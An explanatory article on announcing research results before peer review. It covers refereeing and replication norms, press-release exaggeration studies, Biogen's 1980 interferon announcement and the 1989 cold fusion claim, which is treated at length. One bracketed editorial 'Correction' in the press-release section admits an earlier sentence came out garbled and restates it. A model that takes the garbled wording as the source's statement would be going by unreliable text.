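# Company announcements of AI research results and the cold fusion precedent: what independent validation and peer review should require

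## How a scientific claim is announced, refereed and replicated

Science by press conference means announcing a research result to the news media before other experts have had a chance to examine it. The phrase, usually a criticism, dates from 1980, when the first biotechnology companies were seeking investors. The best-known case is the 1989 press conference in Utah where two chemists claimed to have achieved cold fusion, or nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment. AI companies now announce scientific and mathematical results in a similar way, through blog posts, press calls and social media, often before any outside expert has seen the work. Judging this practice requires some knowledge of how claims are ordinarily examined, by whom and when.

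A claim can go through four stages: an announcement, a preprint, a refereed paper and a replication. Many claims skip some stages, and the order varies.

### The four stages

In an announcement, the producer of a result makes it public through a blog post, press release, press call or social media post. The producer writes the text, picks the day and decides what to show. Colleagues and press officers may read a draft, but no outsider has to approve it. Readers usually get a summary, a few figures and some quotations. The producer chooses whether to supply artefacts, which are the things an outsider needs to check a result, such as data, code, proof files, samples, protocols and logs. The producer also doesn't have to publish corrections, and a company can edit or delete a blog post without marking the change.

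The materials needed to check a result depend on what is claimed. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to a large AI research conference, gives the example of a developer who reports that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a standard test. An outsider needs the prompts, the procedure for judging an answer, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model to check that figure. Developers typically hold back the prompts and the raters' instructions, without which nobody else can test it.

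A preprint is a full paper that its authors post publicly before any journal has reviewed it. Mathematicians and physicists mostly use the server arXiv, and biologists use bioRxiv. Moderators, usually within days, check that a submission is relevant to the field and has the basic form of a research paper, but they do not judge whether the result is right. That is left to readers who take an interest after it is posted. Twenty specialists may read a claimed solution to a famous problem on the first day, while an ordinary preprint may never be checked by a specialist. Readers get the full argument, often with a link to code or data. Authors correct errors by posting a new version, and the server keeps the old ones, so anyone can see what changed.

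Before a journal publishes a refereed paper, the editor chooses outside experts, typically two or three, to review it. They read the manuscript over some weeks or months (a long mathematical proof can take years) and send the editor their objections, which the authors must address. The published text is fixed, and some journals also require the authors to deposit their data and code. If an error surfaces later, the journal publishes a correction or retracts the paper, though this can be slow, and the notice stays attached to the article.

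In a replication, another team tests the same claim with new data or a new experiment, and usually publishes the outcome separately. No editor manages this process or sets a timetable, and it happens only if a team has the funding and a reason to do it. That team needs the original protocol in enough detail to follow, and sometimes materials that only the first team has. A failed replication does not remove the original paper, so somebody has to work out why the two results disagree.

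### What referees do and rarely do

A referee asks whether the methods suit the question, the statistics are sound, the authors credit earlier work and the conclusions follow. The referee works from what the authors sent and assumes in good faith that the measurements took place and the code did what the text describes. Few referees rerun the code or go through raw data, and hardly any repeat an experiment, which could take months and a laboratory they don't have. Mathematics is a partial exception because the argument itself is on the page, but a referee may still take the routine steps of a long proof on trust.

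Peer review misses some faults that a careful reader could catch without a laboratory. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) examined 168 refereed health papers that had only correlational evidence, and estimated that 40% nevertheless stated that one thing causes another. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled Trials With Nonsignificant Outcomes* found spin, meaning wording that makes a finding look better than it was, in 35 of 66 refereed trial reports. Even so, *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* found far fewer speculations and promises in papers than in the press releases and news stories about them. In five of the study's categories, fewer than 6% of papers contained any.

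Editors occasionally ask for more than refereeing. In 1988 *Nature* published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste on an antibody that seemed to keep acting on human white blood cells after being diluted so much that none of it should have remained. The journal had first wanted independent laboratories to repeat the result, and the published paper had co-authors from laboratories in Canada, Italy, Israel and France. The journal's editor, John Maddox, then visited Benveniste's laboratory with the magician James Randi and Walter Stewart, an expert on scientific fraud. They set up a blind test, in which the people counting cells no longer knew which tubes had held the antibody, and the effect that had survived refereeing and repetition by co-authors disappeared.

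### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means getting the same result from the original data, code or materials. It can expose a bug, a copying mistake or a number the data never supported. Errors from a faulty instrument or a biased sample are already in the data, so only replication can expose them.

Scientific organisations define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently. The US National Academies' 2019 report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* uses reproducibility for getting the same result from the same data and code, and replicability for getting consistent results from separate studies of one question, each with its own data. Under the rules by which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, currently awards badges to papers, another team has "reproduced" a result if it relied partly on the authors' artefacts,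 and "replicated" it if it used none of them. A team that writes its own program and runs it on the same public dataset has therefore replicated the result in the ACM's sense but not in the National Academies'. Until 2020, the ACM used the two words the other way round.

Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the ACM has separate badges for artefacts that are available to everyone, artefacts that reviewers have examined, and results that someone has validated, and that a company may show reviewers proprietary material without releasing it. Keeping a dataset secret is therefore no reason to avoid all outside checks.

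Lean is a formal language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier accepted results, and anyone with the files can rerun the check. A theorem that passes is proved, but the check does not show whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

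### How "journal first" became the norm

In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that his journal would not publish findings that had already appeared elsewhere. Samuel Goudsmit of *Physical Review Letters* had stated a similar policy in 1960, but the rule was named after Ingelfinger. Its purpose at first was to ensure originality. In *The Ingelfinger rule*, Relman (1981), a later editor of the journal, defended it as a way to discourage authors from spreading their results in medical newspapers and popular media before publication. *More on the Ingelfinger rule* (Relman, 1988) distinguished the rule, which binds authors, from the news embargo, which is an agreement with journalists about when stories on a forthcoming article may run.

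The Ingelfinger rule had exceptions, including posters and abstracts at scientific meetings, according to Resnik in *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule*. Many of its opponents were reporters. Altman (1996), in *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review*, wrote that critics thought the rule restricted the flow of information, while defenders answered that a paper released before review may be wrong. Some critics suspected that the rule mainly protected journals' income. Other journals adopted it anyway. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin described how *Science* and the *New England Journal* kept researchers from going to the media first by refusing papers from those who had.

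That threat works on people who need to publish in the journal. A company looking for investors may need newspaper coverage more, and Biogen is the standard example.

In January 1980 Charles Weissmann of the University of Zurich and Walter Gilbert of Harvard, both scientific advisers to the two-year-old company Biogen, announced that bacteria carrying a human gene had produced interferon. Interferon is a protein the body uses to fight viruses, and many people then hoped it would treat cancer. It was also scarce. Time's *The Big IF in Cancer* put the main suppliers' 1979 output at 400 milligrams, from 45,000 litres of donated blood. According to Yih (1980), in *Recombinant DNA*, Weissmann spoke to the press almost immediately after presenting the work to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Shares in Schering-Plough, a drug company that owned 16% of Biogen and held the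 exclusive licence to sell its interferon, rose 3⅝ points the day after the news appeared. Time reported a rise of almost eight points but did not say over how many days.

Biogen was not clearly ahead. Yih reported that scientists at a rival, Genentech, had got up to 100,000 molecules of interferon from each bacterium, more than 50,000 times Biogen's reported yield, which implies that Biogen got fewer than two. Yih also quoted an investment firm that explained the timing by saying Schering-Plough needed good news because it was about to lose the patent on an antibiotic that brought in at least 40% of its worldwide earnings. Yih was writing in a radical magazine hostile to commercial biotechnology, and the motive is an analyst's guess, but the share prices were public.

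The best-remembered criticism was "Gene Cloning by Press Conference", which the *New England Journal* published that March. Its author, Spyros Andreopoulos, worked in publicity himself, as a public affairs officer at Stanford's medical school. The article also criticized Genentech, which had announced its bacterial insulin in September 1978.

Biogen's claim was true. Weissmann's group published its paper in *Nature* in the same month as Andreopoulos's attack. In October, *Human leukocyte interferon produced by E. coli is biologically active* (1980), a *Nature* paper from the Genentech side, reported 250 million units of interferon per litre of bacterial culture, and the product protected squirrel monkeys from a lethal virus. Alpha interferon became Biogen's first main product, according to MIT News, though the company had no significant sales until 1990. The objection was that investors could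 act in January on a result that outside scientists could not examine in print until March. A yield of a molecule or two per cell was also far too low to make a cheap drug.

The norm continued to weaken after that. Greene, in *Is Quality a Casualty in the Race to Publish?*, described an IBM advance in superconductors from the late 1980s that most scientists learned about from newspapers, six weeks before *Physical Review Letters* published the details. Russo wrote in *Bypassing Peer Review* that companies sometimes took results to the press without first submitting them to a journal.

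### How far press releases go beyond the papers

Even when journal publication comes first, the press release can claim more than the paper. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 health-related press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers than the paper gave, stronger causal claims than the paper drew from correlational data, and conclusions about humans from animal or cell research that went beyond the paper's own. Because they used the paper as the baseline, whatever its own faults, their method cannot assess an announcement that has no paper behind it.

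*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) then replicated the study with 348 press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015.

| Kind of exaggeration | Sample | Press releases that exaggerate | News that exaggerates when the press release does | News that exaggerates when the press release does not |
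|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Humans from non-human studies | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Humans from non-human studies | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

Bratton and colleagues found that the link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news held up for causal claims and for animal research, but not for advice. They suspect their definition of exaggeration is the reason, because a press officer who adds a warning not to overindulge in chocolate counts as exaggerating if the paper didn't include the warning.

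Neither study found a statistically significant gain in coverage from exaggeration, but that doesn't prove there is no gain. All six comparisons lean towards a gain, by between 1 and 12 percentage points, and a Dutch study of 129 press releases found exaggerated ones 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled and should read: "That does not rule out a small gain: all six comparisons lean the same way, by between 1 and 12 percentage points, and a Dutch study of 129 press releases found exaggerated ones 1.5 times as likely to make the news."]

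*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) followed with a randomised trial of 312 health press releases, which nine British press offices submitted just before issue. The researchers randomly assigned each release one of four suggested edits: matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, doing both, or swapping in a harmless synonym. The offices could refuse, and they accepted the change in 35 of the 59 releases whose main claims needed toning down or firming up. News headlines then matched the evidence in 56% of cases with the intervention and 52% without it. The gap is small partly because most of the untouched releases were already careful. When the researchers sorted releases by their final content, the figures were 60% for those that matched the evidence and 32% for those that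 did not, but that comparison is no longer random and so shows only a correlation. Caution did not measurably reduce coverage, as 55% of releases made the news in both groups.

Press offices may also have changed their habits unprompted. In a 2020 paper, Bratton and colleagues found causal overstatement in 28% of press releases from the first half of 2014 and 13% from the first half of 2015, just after the original study came out. The 2011 rate was 19% by a similar definition, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

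The problem persists. In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) scored 61 university press releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease that researchers associate with repeated blows to the head. They found that 39 used stronger causal language than the abstract of the corresponding paper. Their score is crude because it averages points for words on a fixed list, regardless of context. The widest gap in the sample came from a press release that contained only one of the listed words.

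## The cold fusion announcement and its collapse in 1989

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton in England announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water. Their apparatus would have fitted in a first-year chemistry laboratory. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, powers the sun. It normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees because nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, physicists had spent thirty years and perhaps $10 billion trying to harness fusion and had not yet got any useful energy from it.

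### The cell and its excess heat

The cell was a glass vacuum flask of heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. Dissolved lithium deuteroxide let the water carry a current. The cathode, or negative electrode, was usually a palladium rod 1 to 4 mm thick and up to 10 cm long, with a platinum wire wound around it as the anode. The current split the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbled off at the anode, and deuterium. Some of the deuterium bubbled off at the cathode, and some soaked into the palladium.

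Fleischmann and Pons (1989), in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, argued that the voltage squeezed deuterium into palladium with the equivalent of 10²⁶ atmospheres of pressure, so that some nuclei might collide closely enough to fuse. A US Department of Energy panel set up to examine the claim put the equivalent pressure at only about 15,000 atmospheres (Energy Research Advisory Board, *Cold Fusion Research*, 1989). The panel added that deuterium nuclei are more than twice as far apart in palladium as in deuterium gas, which does not fuse.

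The main evidence was heat. The flask stood in a water bath at constant temperature, and its contents settled at some temperature above the bath. The hotter they were, the faster heat leaked out. To find how many degrees corresponded to a watt, the experimenters switched on a small electric heater of known power inside the cell and measured the temperature rise. They could then calculate the cell's heat output from the temperature difference between its contents and the bath.

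The experimenter then compares this output with the electrical power going in, which is voltage times current. Some of that power splits the water and leaves with the gas instead of becoming heat. For heavy water this share is about 1.53 volts times the current, so:

excess heat = measured heat − (cell voltage − 1.53 volts) × current

Suppose a cell runs at 5 volts and 0.2 amperes. It draws 1 watt, of which 0.31 watts leaves as chemical energy in the gas, so the calorimeter should read 0.69 watts. If it reads 0.79, the excess heat is 0.1 watts.

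A fairly small error in any of these terms can produce an excess like that. If the deuterium and oxygen recombine inside the flask, they give back up to 0.31 watts as heat. The Energy Research Advisory Board panel pointed out that only two of nine Utah cells showed more excess heat than full recombination could supply, and only slightly more. Fleischmann and Pons countered that the amount of heavy water they had to add over long runs matched what they expected if the gases escaped.

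Calibration is harder to defend, because a flask usually loses more heat per degree when it is hot than when it is cool. An experimenter who calibrates by adding heater power to an already hot cell, and then applies the measured heat loss per degree to the whole temperature difference, will overestimate the heat. According to the panel, a calibration error of a few percent would invalidate nearly all the reports of excess heat. In several laboratories the whole effect was about half a degree.

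The Utah figures also involved considerable extrapolation. The largest excess heat output in the paper, 26.8 watts, came from a rod 1.25 cm long, and the authors had multiplied the result by eight to represent a 10 cm rod. The paper expressed each rod's excess heat as three different percentages. Measured against all the power the cells drew, the excess never passed 53%. The third set of percentages assumed a different reaction at the anode and a cell running at only 0.5 volts. Its highest figure was 1,224%, which the authors later corrected to 308%. Newspapers repeated a ratio of four watts out for one watt in. Nathan Lewis, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), concluded that this ratio came from a mistaken calculation rather than a measurement.

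The paper also reported no heat measurements on control cells. The obvious control was the same cell with ordinary water, in which nobody expected fusion.

### Why the university went to the press

Competition with Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, also in Utah, strongly influenced the timing of the announcement. Jones had worked on another form of cold fusion since 1982 and was finding a few neutrons, but no heat, in similar cells. According to Physics Today, he learned of the Pons and Fleischmann work in December 1988 and proposed a collaboration, which never happened. In February, Pons and Fleischmann learned that Jones planned to report his results at a physics meeting in May, and asked him to wait. The two sides agreed to send their papers to *Nature* together from the Salt Lake City airport on 24 March.

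The press conference took place the day before. That day, Jones learned that the chemists had already submitted a paper to *Nature*. He considered the agreement broken and mailed his own paper the next day. *Observation of Cold Nuclear Fusion in Condensed Matter* (Jones, Palmer and colleagues, 1989) was dated 23 March in manuscript and appeared in *Nature* in April. *Nature* never published the chemists' paper. Its editor, John Maddox, who had investigated Benveniste's laboratory the year before, asked for more details, and the chemists withdrew the manuscript, saying they were too busy.

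The university was also concerned about patents. Ventura (2026), in *Cold Fusion & The Hype Cycle*, an article on an alternative-science website, reports that the university told Congress in writing that patent advice had kept it from sharing results, even with national laboratories, until the information was in a filed application. This explains the earlier secrecy better than it explains the press conference, since an application protects an invention without publicity. Publicity was useful for establishing priority over Jones and for raising money. On 26 April the university's president, Chase Peterson, suggested to a House committee that Congress contribute $25 million to $40 million towards a $100 million cold fusion institute.

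The *Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry* received Pons and Fleischmann's paper on 13 March and a revised version on 22 March, the day before the press conference, and published it on 10 April. Any refereeing therefore took nine days at most. The paper appeared 18 days after the press conference, compared with two months in the Biogen case, but it did not contain enough detail for others to check the reported heat.

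The paper was also more modest than the announcement. According to the press release, the discovery would be "relatively easy to make into a usable technology", and the university's vice president for research told reporters that the experiment was easy once you knew how. The paper stated that its results raised more questions than they answered. Some scientists were wary from the start. Robert Sachs, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the use of a press conference "makes you suspicious."

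### Copying a cell from photographs

Within hours of the announcement, laboratories around the world began trying to repeat the experiment without knowing its details. Physics Today described chemists working out the size of the cell from newspaper pictures, and an MIT team of nearly 40 people who began each day by "reviewing the rumors".

*Quest for Fusion* (1989), published in Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science, gives Caltech's account of its attempt to reproduce the result. Two young researchers in Lewis's laboratory started the day after the press conference with a $60 bottle of heavy water. The newspaper had not named the substance dissolved in it, so they guessed, wrongly, perchloric acid and then lithium perchlorate. They learned on 29 March that the solution was alkaline, but they didn't know it was lithium deuteroxide until a much-faxed copy of the cold fusion paper reached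 them, by 1 April at the latest. Their palladium wire was also much too thin. By then palladium was so scarce that Lewis sent a colleague to Long Beach for what he called the last piece in southern California.

On 19 April, they heard a rumour that the palladium had to be cast. They spent that night melting palladium in a geology laboratory's furnace, but later learned that Pons and Fleischmann had used ordinary extruded wire.

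Vishniac (1989), in *Electrochemically Induced Nuclear Fusion of Deuterium (preprint)*, reported on the internet forum sci.physics on 31 March that the paper was all over his astronomy department in Texas, though his copy lacked a table. The university did little to help. When Pons gave a seminar in Utah the same day, the university limited entry mainly to its own science and engineering staff, banned recording and put a dean at the door to turn strangers away, according to Donn Seeley, a Utah computer scientist writing in the same discussion. Pons also warned people not to repeat the experiment before reading the articles or consulting him, because a palladium cube in an early cell had partly melted and vaporised, destroying the cell and part of the fume cupboard.

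The next day Yosi Hoshen of AT&T Bell Laboratories asked in the forum whether anyone in Utah had run the cell with ordinary water.

In the first weeks, a negative result proved little because nobody outside the original team had the full experimental procedure. Supporters could say that the metal was wrong or that the current had not run long enough. A physical argument that did not depend on the procedure was more damaging.

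### The missing neutrons

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they almost always form either helium-3 and a neutron, releasing 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV), or tritium (hydrogen with two neutrons) and a proton, releasing 4.03 MeV. These two reactions are about equally common. A third, which makes helium-4 and a gamma ray, is about ten million times rarer.

The average release is therefore 3.65 MeV. One MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so each fusion gives about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule a second, and so

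1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second for each watt.

Half of these produce a neutron, which makes nearly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat.

Fleischmann and Pons reported 1.75 watts of excess heat and about 40,000 neutrons a second from a rod 4 mm thick at a current density of 64 milliamperes per square centimetre. That much heat should come with 1.5 trillion neutrons a second, nearly 40 million times the reported number. The panel and Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, from June 1989, both put the shortfall at a factor of a billion. The magazine's expected neutron rate fits the hottest cells in the paper, at about 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium, better than the rod that supplied the neutron count. The factor of 40 million is the fairer comparison because it uses heat and neutron figures from the same rod.

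A trillion neutrons a second would also have been dangerous. Charles Barnes, a Caltech physicist, noted that Pons and Fleischmann "were still around to tell their tale". He recalled that when his own group's first cell produced no neutrons, he felt disappointed and then relieved, because the group had not taken adequate precautions.

The two chemists wrote in their paper that the heat would require between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ fusions a second, while their tritium measurements implied 10,000 to 20,000. They concluded that most of the energy came from "an hitherto unknown nuclear process or processes". They reasoned that the heat was too great to be chemical and so had to be nuclear, which depended on the heat measurement being accurate.

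Others tried to explain how fusion might occur without the neutrons. One idea was that palladium might favour the reaction that makes tritium. The Energy Research Advisory Board panel answered that the new tritium nuclei would fly off at high speed and strike deuterium, which would still release about 100 million neutrons a second for each watt. Chemists at Utah proposed that the nuclei formed helium-4 and passed the energy to the metal as heat instead of emitting a gamma ray. That would require a new nuclear process and would leave helium behind. Early reports of helium from Utah did not hold up, and in one case the helium turned out to be contamination from the air. Researchers at Caltech melted used electrodes to look for trapped helium and found none.

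The calculation shows that any excess heat did not come from the known fusion reactions of deuterium, but it does not rule out that there was excess heat.

### What the laboratories found

The Caltech team grew to about 20 people. They put cells in a neutron detector designed for studying reactions inside stars, and also used two kinds of gamma-ray counter. They estimated that the neutron detector was 100,000 times more sensitive than Utah's. One cell with the right electrolyte, current and amount of palladium ran for more than 450 hours while identical cells ran in calorimeters. The team found no fusion products and no excess heat.

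They then copied the Utah flask from press photographs, using Pons's finger for scale, and added holes for thermometers in several places. Pons and Fleischmann had relied on gas bubbles to stir the liquid, but the bubbles in the copy did not keep the temperature even. A single thermometer in a warm spot would therefore read too high, and the calculation would turn a small temperature error into a large amount of apparent heat. This showed how the Utah measurement could have gone wrong, but not that it did, because the copy was approximate and nobody at Caltech had examined the original.

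The Caltech group also had several false alarms. A Geiger counter that clicked faster and faster near a cell was responding to the radium paint on a researcher's watch. A faulty connector caused a false burst of neutrons, and a dying battery made one calorimeter seem to run hot. In its summary for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989), Sandia National Laboratories also reported "unexpected" false signals of neutron bursts, along with cells that ran for up to 45 days without heat, tritium or neutrons.

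MIT's best-known contribution was to examine the gamma-ray evidence. A neutron that escapes into the surrounding water slows down until a hydrogen nucleus captures it and emits a 2.22 MeV gamma ray. Fleischmann and Pons had published a graph with a peak near that energy as proof of neutrons. The MIT group put a known neutron source in water and recorded what such a peak should look like. The American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989) summarised three faults that Richard Petrasso reported in the Utah graph. The peak was narrower than that type of detector can produce, and the graph lacked the bump that appears at lower energies when gamma rays scatter in the detector. The neutron rate that the chemists had calculated from their gamma-ray data was also 40 times too high.

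In a list of errata, the chemists reduced the vertical scale of the graph from 25,000 counts to 1,000, changed the counting time from 48 hours to 10, and added a co-author they had left out, Marvin Hawkins. In May, Pons admitted errors in the neutron data but stood by the heat measurements. Later, a University of Utah group led by Michael Salamon set up detectors in Pons's laboratory. They found no neutrons above background in 67 hours with several cells running, and no gamma rays from fusion in 831.5 hours.

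Harwell, the British atomic energy laboratory, was harder to dismiss as hostile because Fleischmann was a consultant there. Its team tested palladium as rods, cast metal, beads and ribbons over a wide range of currents, and ran some cells for as long as 33 days. It found neither excess heat nor fusion products. It also ran more control cells than test cells, which none of the groups reporting heat had done. The panel's figures for some of the groups show this difference in the use of controls.

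| Group | Test cells | Controls | Excess heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah (Fleischmann and Pons) | 9 | None | 5–111% |
| Texas A&M (Bockris) | 10 | Platinum cathode | 5–25%, in 3 cells |
| Minnesota (Oriani) | 3 | Ordinary water | 2–21%, in 2 cells |
| Caltech (Lewis) | 5 | Ordinary water | None |
| Harwell (Williams) | 11 | Ordinary water and platinum cathode, 14 cells | None |

The panel listed five groups, including Utah, with written reports of excess heat and thirteen that found none. The count alone settles little, because an erratic effect might show up in some laboratories and not in others. But the panel could find no difference in metal, heavy water or current that separated the two lists. A need for long charging times did not explain the failures either, because deuterium should fill a 1 mm cathode in about two hours. When groups with positive results gave cells or materials to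 other laboratories, those laboratories mostly found no excess heat.

Several early confirmations failed. A team at Georgia Tech withdrew its report of neutrons after finding that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. Charles Martin's group at Texas A&M announced 20% to 80% excess energy on 11 April and retracted the claim when panel members visited on 19 June. Physicists at Frascati in Italy reported neutron bursts from titanium in deuterium gas but could not confirm them later.

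Douglas Morrison, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN who ran a cold fusion newsletter, saw this as a familiar pattern. In his account, a striking announcement is quickly followed by confirmations, then negative results gradually become as common as positive ones, and finally a large number of negative results arrive. This order makes sense if researchers who see a signal announce it at once, while those who see nothing keep checking their equipment.

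### Baltimore and the Energy Department panel

Caltech had planned to publish a refereed paper before saying anything in public. The plan changed because of the House hearing of 26 April, where the committee seemed receptive to Peterson's request for money. Lewis watched all six hours of the hearing on tape and decided to present the results at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore on 1 May. Colleagues in California faxed him the last figures that day. So one of the main refutations also reached the public before any journal had refereed it, although Lewis presented his data to physicists who could question him.

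Nearly 40 people spoke in Baltimore over two days. Pons and Fleischmann had declined an invitation. Lewis reviewed the calorimetry, and Steven Koonin, a Caltech theorist, spoke of "incompetence and perhaps delusion". Most of the other speakers reported that they had looked for cold fusion and found no sign of it. Jones defended his much weaker neutron signal, which had no use as an energy source. A Yale and Brookhaven group with a more sensitive detector found no neutrons, even down to 1/40 of his rate. A week later, chemists at an Electrochemical Society meeting in Los Angeles were still reporting excess heat, including one burst that reportedly reached 50 times the electrical input.

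By then the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, had asked for the panel. Its members visited six laboratories in June and July and saw no cell producing excess heat during those visits. They also asked about the large heat bursts, but nobody had described one in writing, and the panel called them "mysterious and perplexing". Koonin was a member, as was Mark Wrighton, whose MIT group had found no heat. Supporters of cold fusion had some reason to object to these appointments, but anyone can check the neutron arithmetic.

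The full advisory board unanimously approved the final report on 8 November. The panel found no convincing evidence that the heat came from a nuclear process or would lead to a useful source of energy. It advised against special funding or a research centre, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. It recommended that these experiments use closed cells that recombine all the gas, which removes the need for the doubtful 1.53-volt correction, and measure heat and fusion products simultaneously in the same cell. It also recommended that groups exchange materials. Physics Today reported that the panel had used an estimate of $40 million for worldwide spending on the question so far.

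The panel did not declare cold fusion impossible. Its co-chairman Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize in physics, persuaded the others to add a preamble. It acknowledged that even the strongest supporters could not produce the effect reliably, so they could attribute any failed experiment to unknown causes, and nobody could prove or disprove every claim. The other members insisted on a blunter closing point, that fusion of this kind would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in half a century. Small groups kept working on it. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) treats the field's exclusion as a case study in scientific gatekeeping, but a Google-funded team that reopened the question found no evidence of cold fusion (Physics World, *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists*, 2019).

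## Cold fusion research since 1989 and the dispute over its lesson

The University of Utah closed its cold fusion institute in 1991, after it failed to replicate the original results, according to Physics World. Pons and Fleischmann left in 1992 for the south of France, where a subsidiary of Toyota paid for a new laboratory. Japan's trade ministry committed $30 million over four years. Small groups elsewhere continued the research, mostly under the name low-energy nuclear reactions, or LENR.

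Most scientists conclude from this history that two chemists announced a result too early and that careful experiments then discredited it. Messinger and colleagues disagree. They don't defend the press conference, but they argue that scientists also dismissed the claim too early, and that journals then stopped examining the work of those who continued. They disclose their own stake. Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler belong to an MIT team with government funding for LENR research, and Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, has defended the field since at least 2015.

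### The case against the gatekeepers

Much of Messinger and colleagues' argument concerns the consequences of different mistakes. An emergency room tests many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be far worse. The philosopher Heather Douglas uses this example to argue that scientists should also weigh the consequences of error. Wrongly dismissing cold fusion could have deprived the world of a cheap, clean source of energy. Messinger and colleagues therefore think the Energy Department's 1989 panel should have looked for convincing evidence that there was no useful effect, rather than convincing evidence that there was one. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, had already drawn the parallel with scientists who may lose their reputations for warning of technological catastrophes.

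This is a good argument for a cheap test. If success would be worth $1 trillion and a decent test costs $10 million, the test is worth paying for at odds of one in 100,000. But the size of the payoff is not evidence that the claim is true, and each competent test that fails lowers the odds. Anyone can promise $1 trillion, so a funder who applied this rule to every such promise would soon run out of money. The 1989 panel favoured modest support, which is close to what this argument justifies.

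Their point about replication is stronger. They say a real replication needs the complete protocol and matching materials and measurements, with only deliberate departures from the original. Hardly any experiment in 1989 met that standard. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher who had early access to Fleischmann, recalled that the best early description was in a patent application that became public about a year after the announcement. He also reported that Pons and Fleischmann got excess heat from only 10–20% of their cathodes, whereas MIT's well-known negative result came from a single cathode.

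If each cathode works with probability p, then n cathodes all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 10% success rate, all eleven of Harwell's test cells would fail 31% of the time, and a laboratory would need 29 cells to bring its chance of missing the effect below 5%. At 20%, Harwell's chance of missing it drops to 9%, and 14 cells are enough. A null result from one laboratory was therefore fairly weak evidence, though null results from thirteen laboratories are much stronger unless they all made the same mistake. The 1989 paper gave positive figures for all nine cells, so readers had little reason to expect so many failures, which only the two chemists could have disclosed.

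Michael McKubre, an electrochemist and a leading figure in the field, knew of only one exact copy of the Utah experiment, which a team of engineers under Lonchampt reported in 1996. The team found excess heat of up to 5% below 70°C, about 10% between 70°C and 99°C, and up to 150% at boiling. Heat is also hardest to measure at boiling, because an experimenter who counts escaping droplets as steam will overestimate the energy that left the cell.

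Messinger and colleagues also blame ridicule. In March 1990 David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery, even a little unqualified vituperation" would have finished cold fusion sooner. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, had sent *Physical Review Letters* a paper on how a metal lattice might make fusion possible. He wrote that he was met with contempt, and he resigned from the American Physical Society. For many years arXiv refused papers on cold fusion.

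David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides of the dispute, said in 1994 that refereed journals almost never published cold fusion papers, and that researchers in the field felt so besieged that they rarely criticised each other, which let "crackpots flourish". Exclusion from the journals had left the serious researchers without the criticism they most needed.

*Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a sceptical post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, responded to an essay by Price by pointing out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. Their absence, like that of the neutrons, is evidence only against the known reactions. But the field's supporters concede serious faults in the original work. In *Cold fusion*, a letter to *Nature*, Josephson (2012) rejected the label "pathological science" but accepted that the 1989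 nuclear measurements contained errors. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, which also defends the field, reports that the manuscript the chemists first submitted put the gamma-ray peak at about 2.5 MeV. They changed the manuscript before publication, after Fleischmann learned at a seminar that the energy was wrong.

### The 2004 review

In 2004 the Energy Department reviewed cold fusion again at the request of LENR researchers. Eighteen reviewers read a survey of the evidence by Hagelstein, McKubre and others, and nine also attended a one-day meeting. One-third of the eighteen were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions had taken place, a larger share than the field's reputation would suggest.

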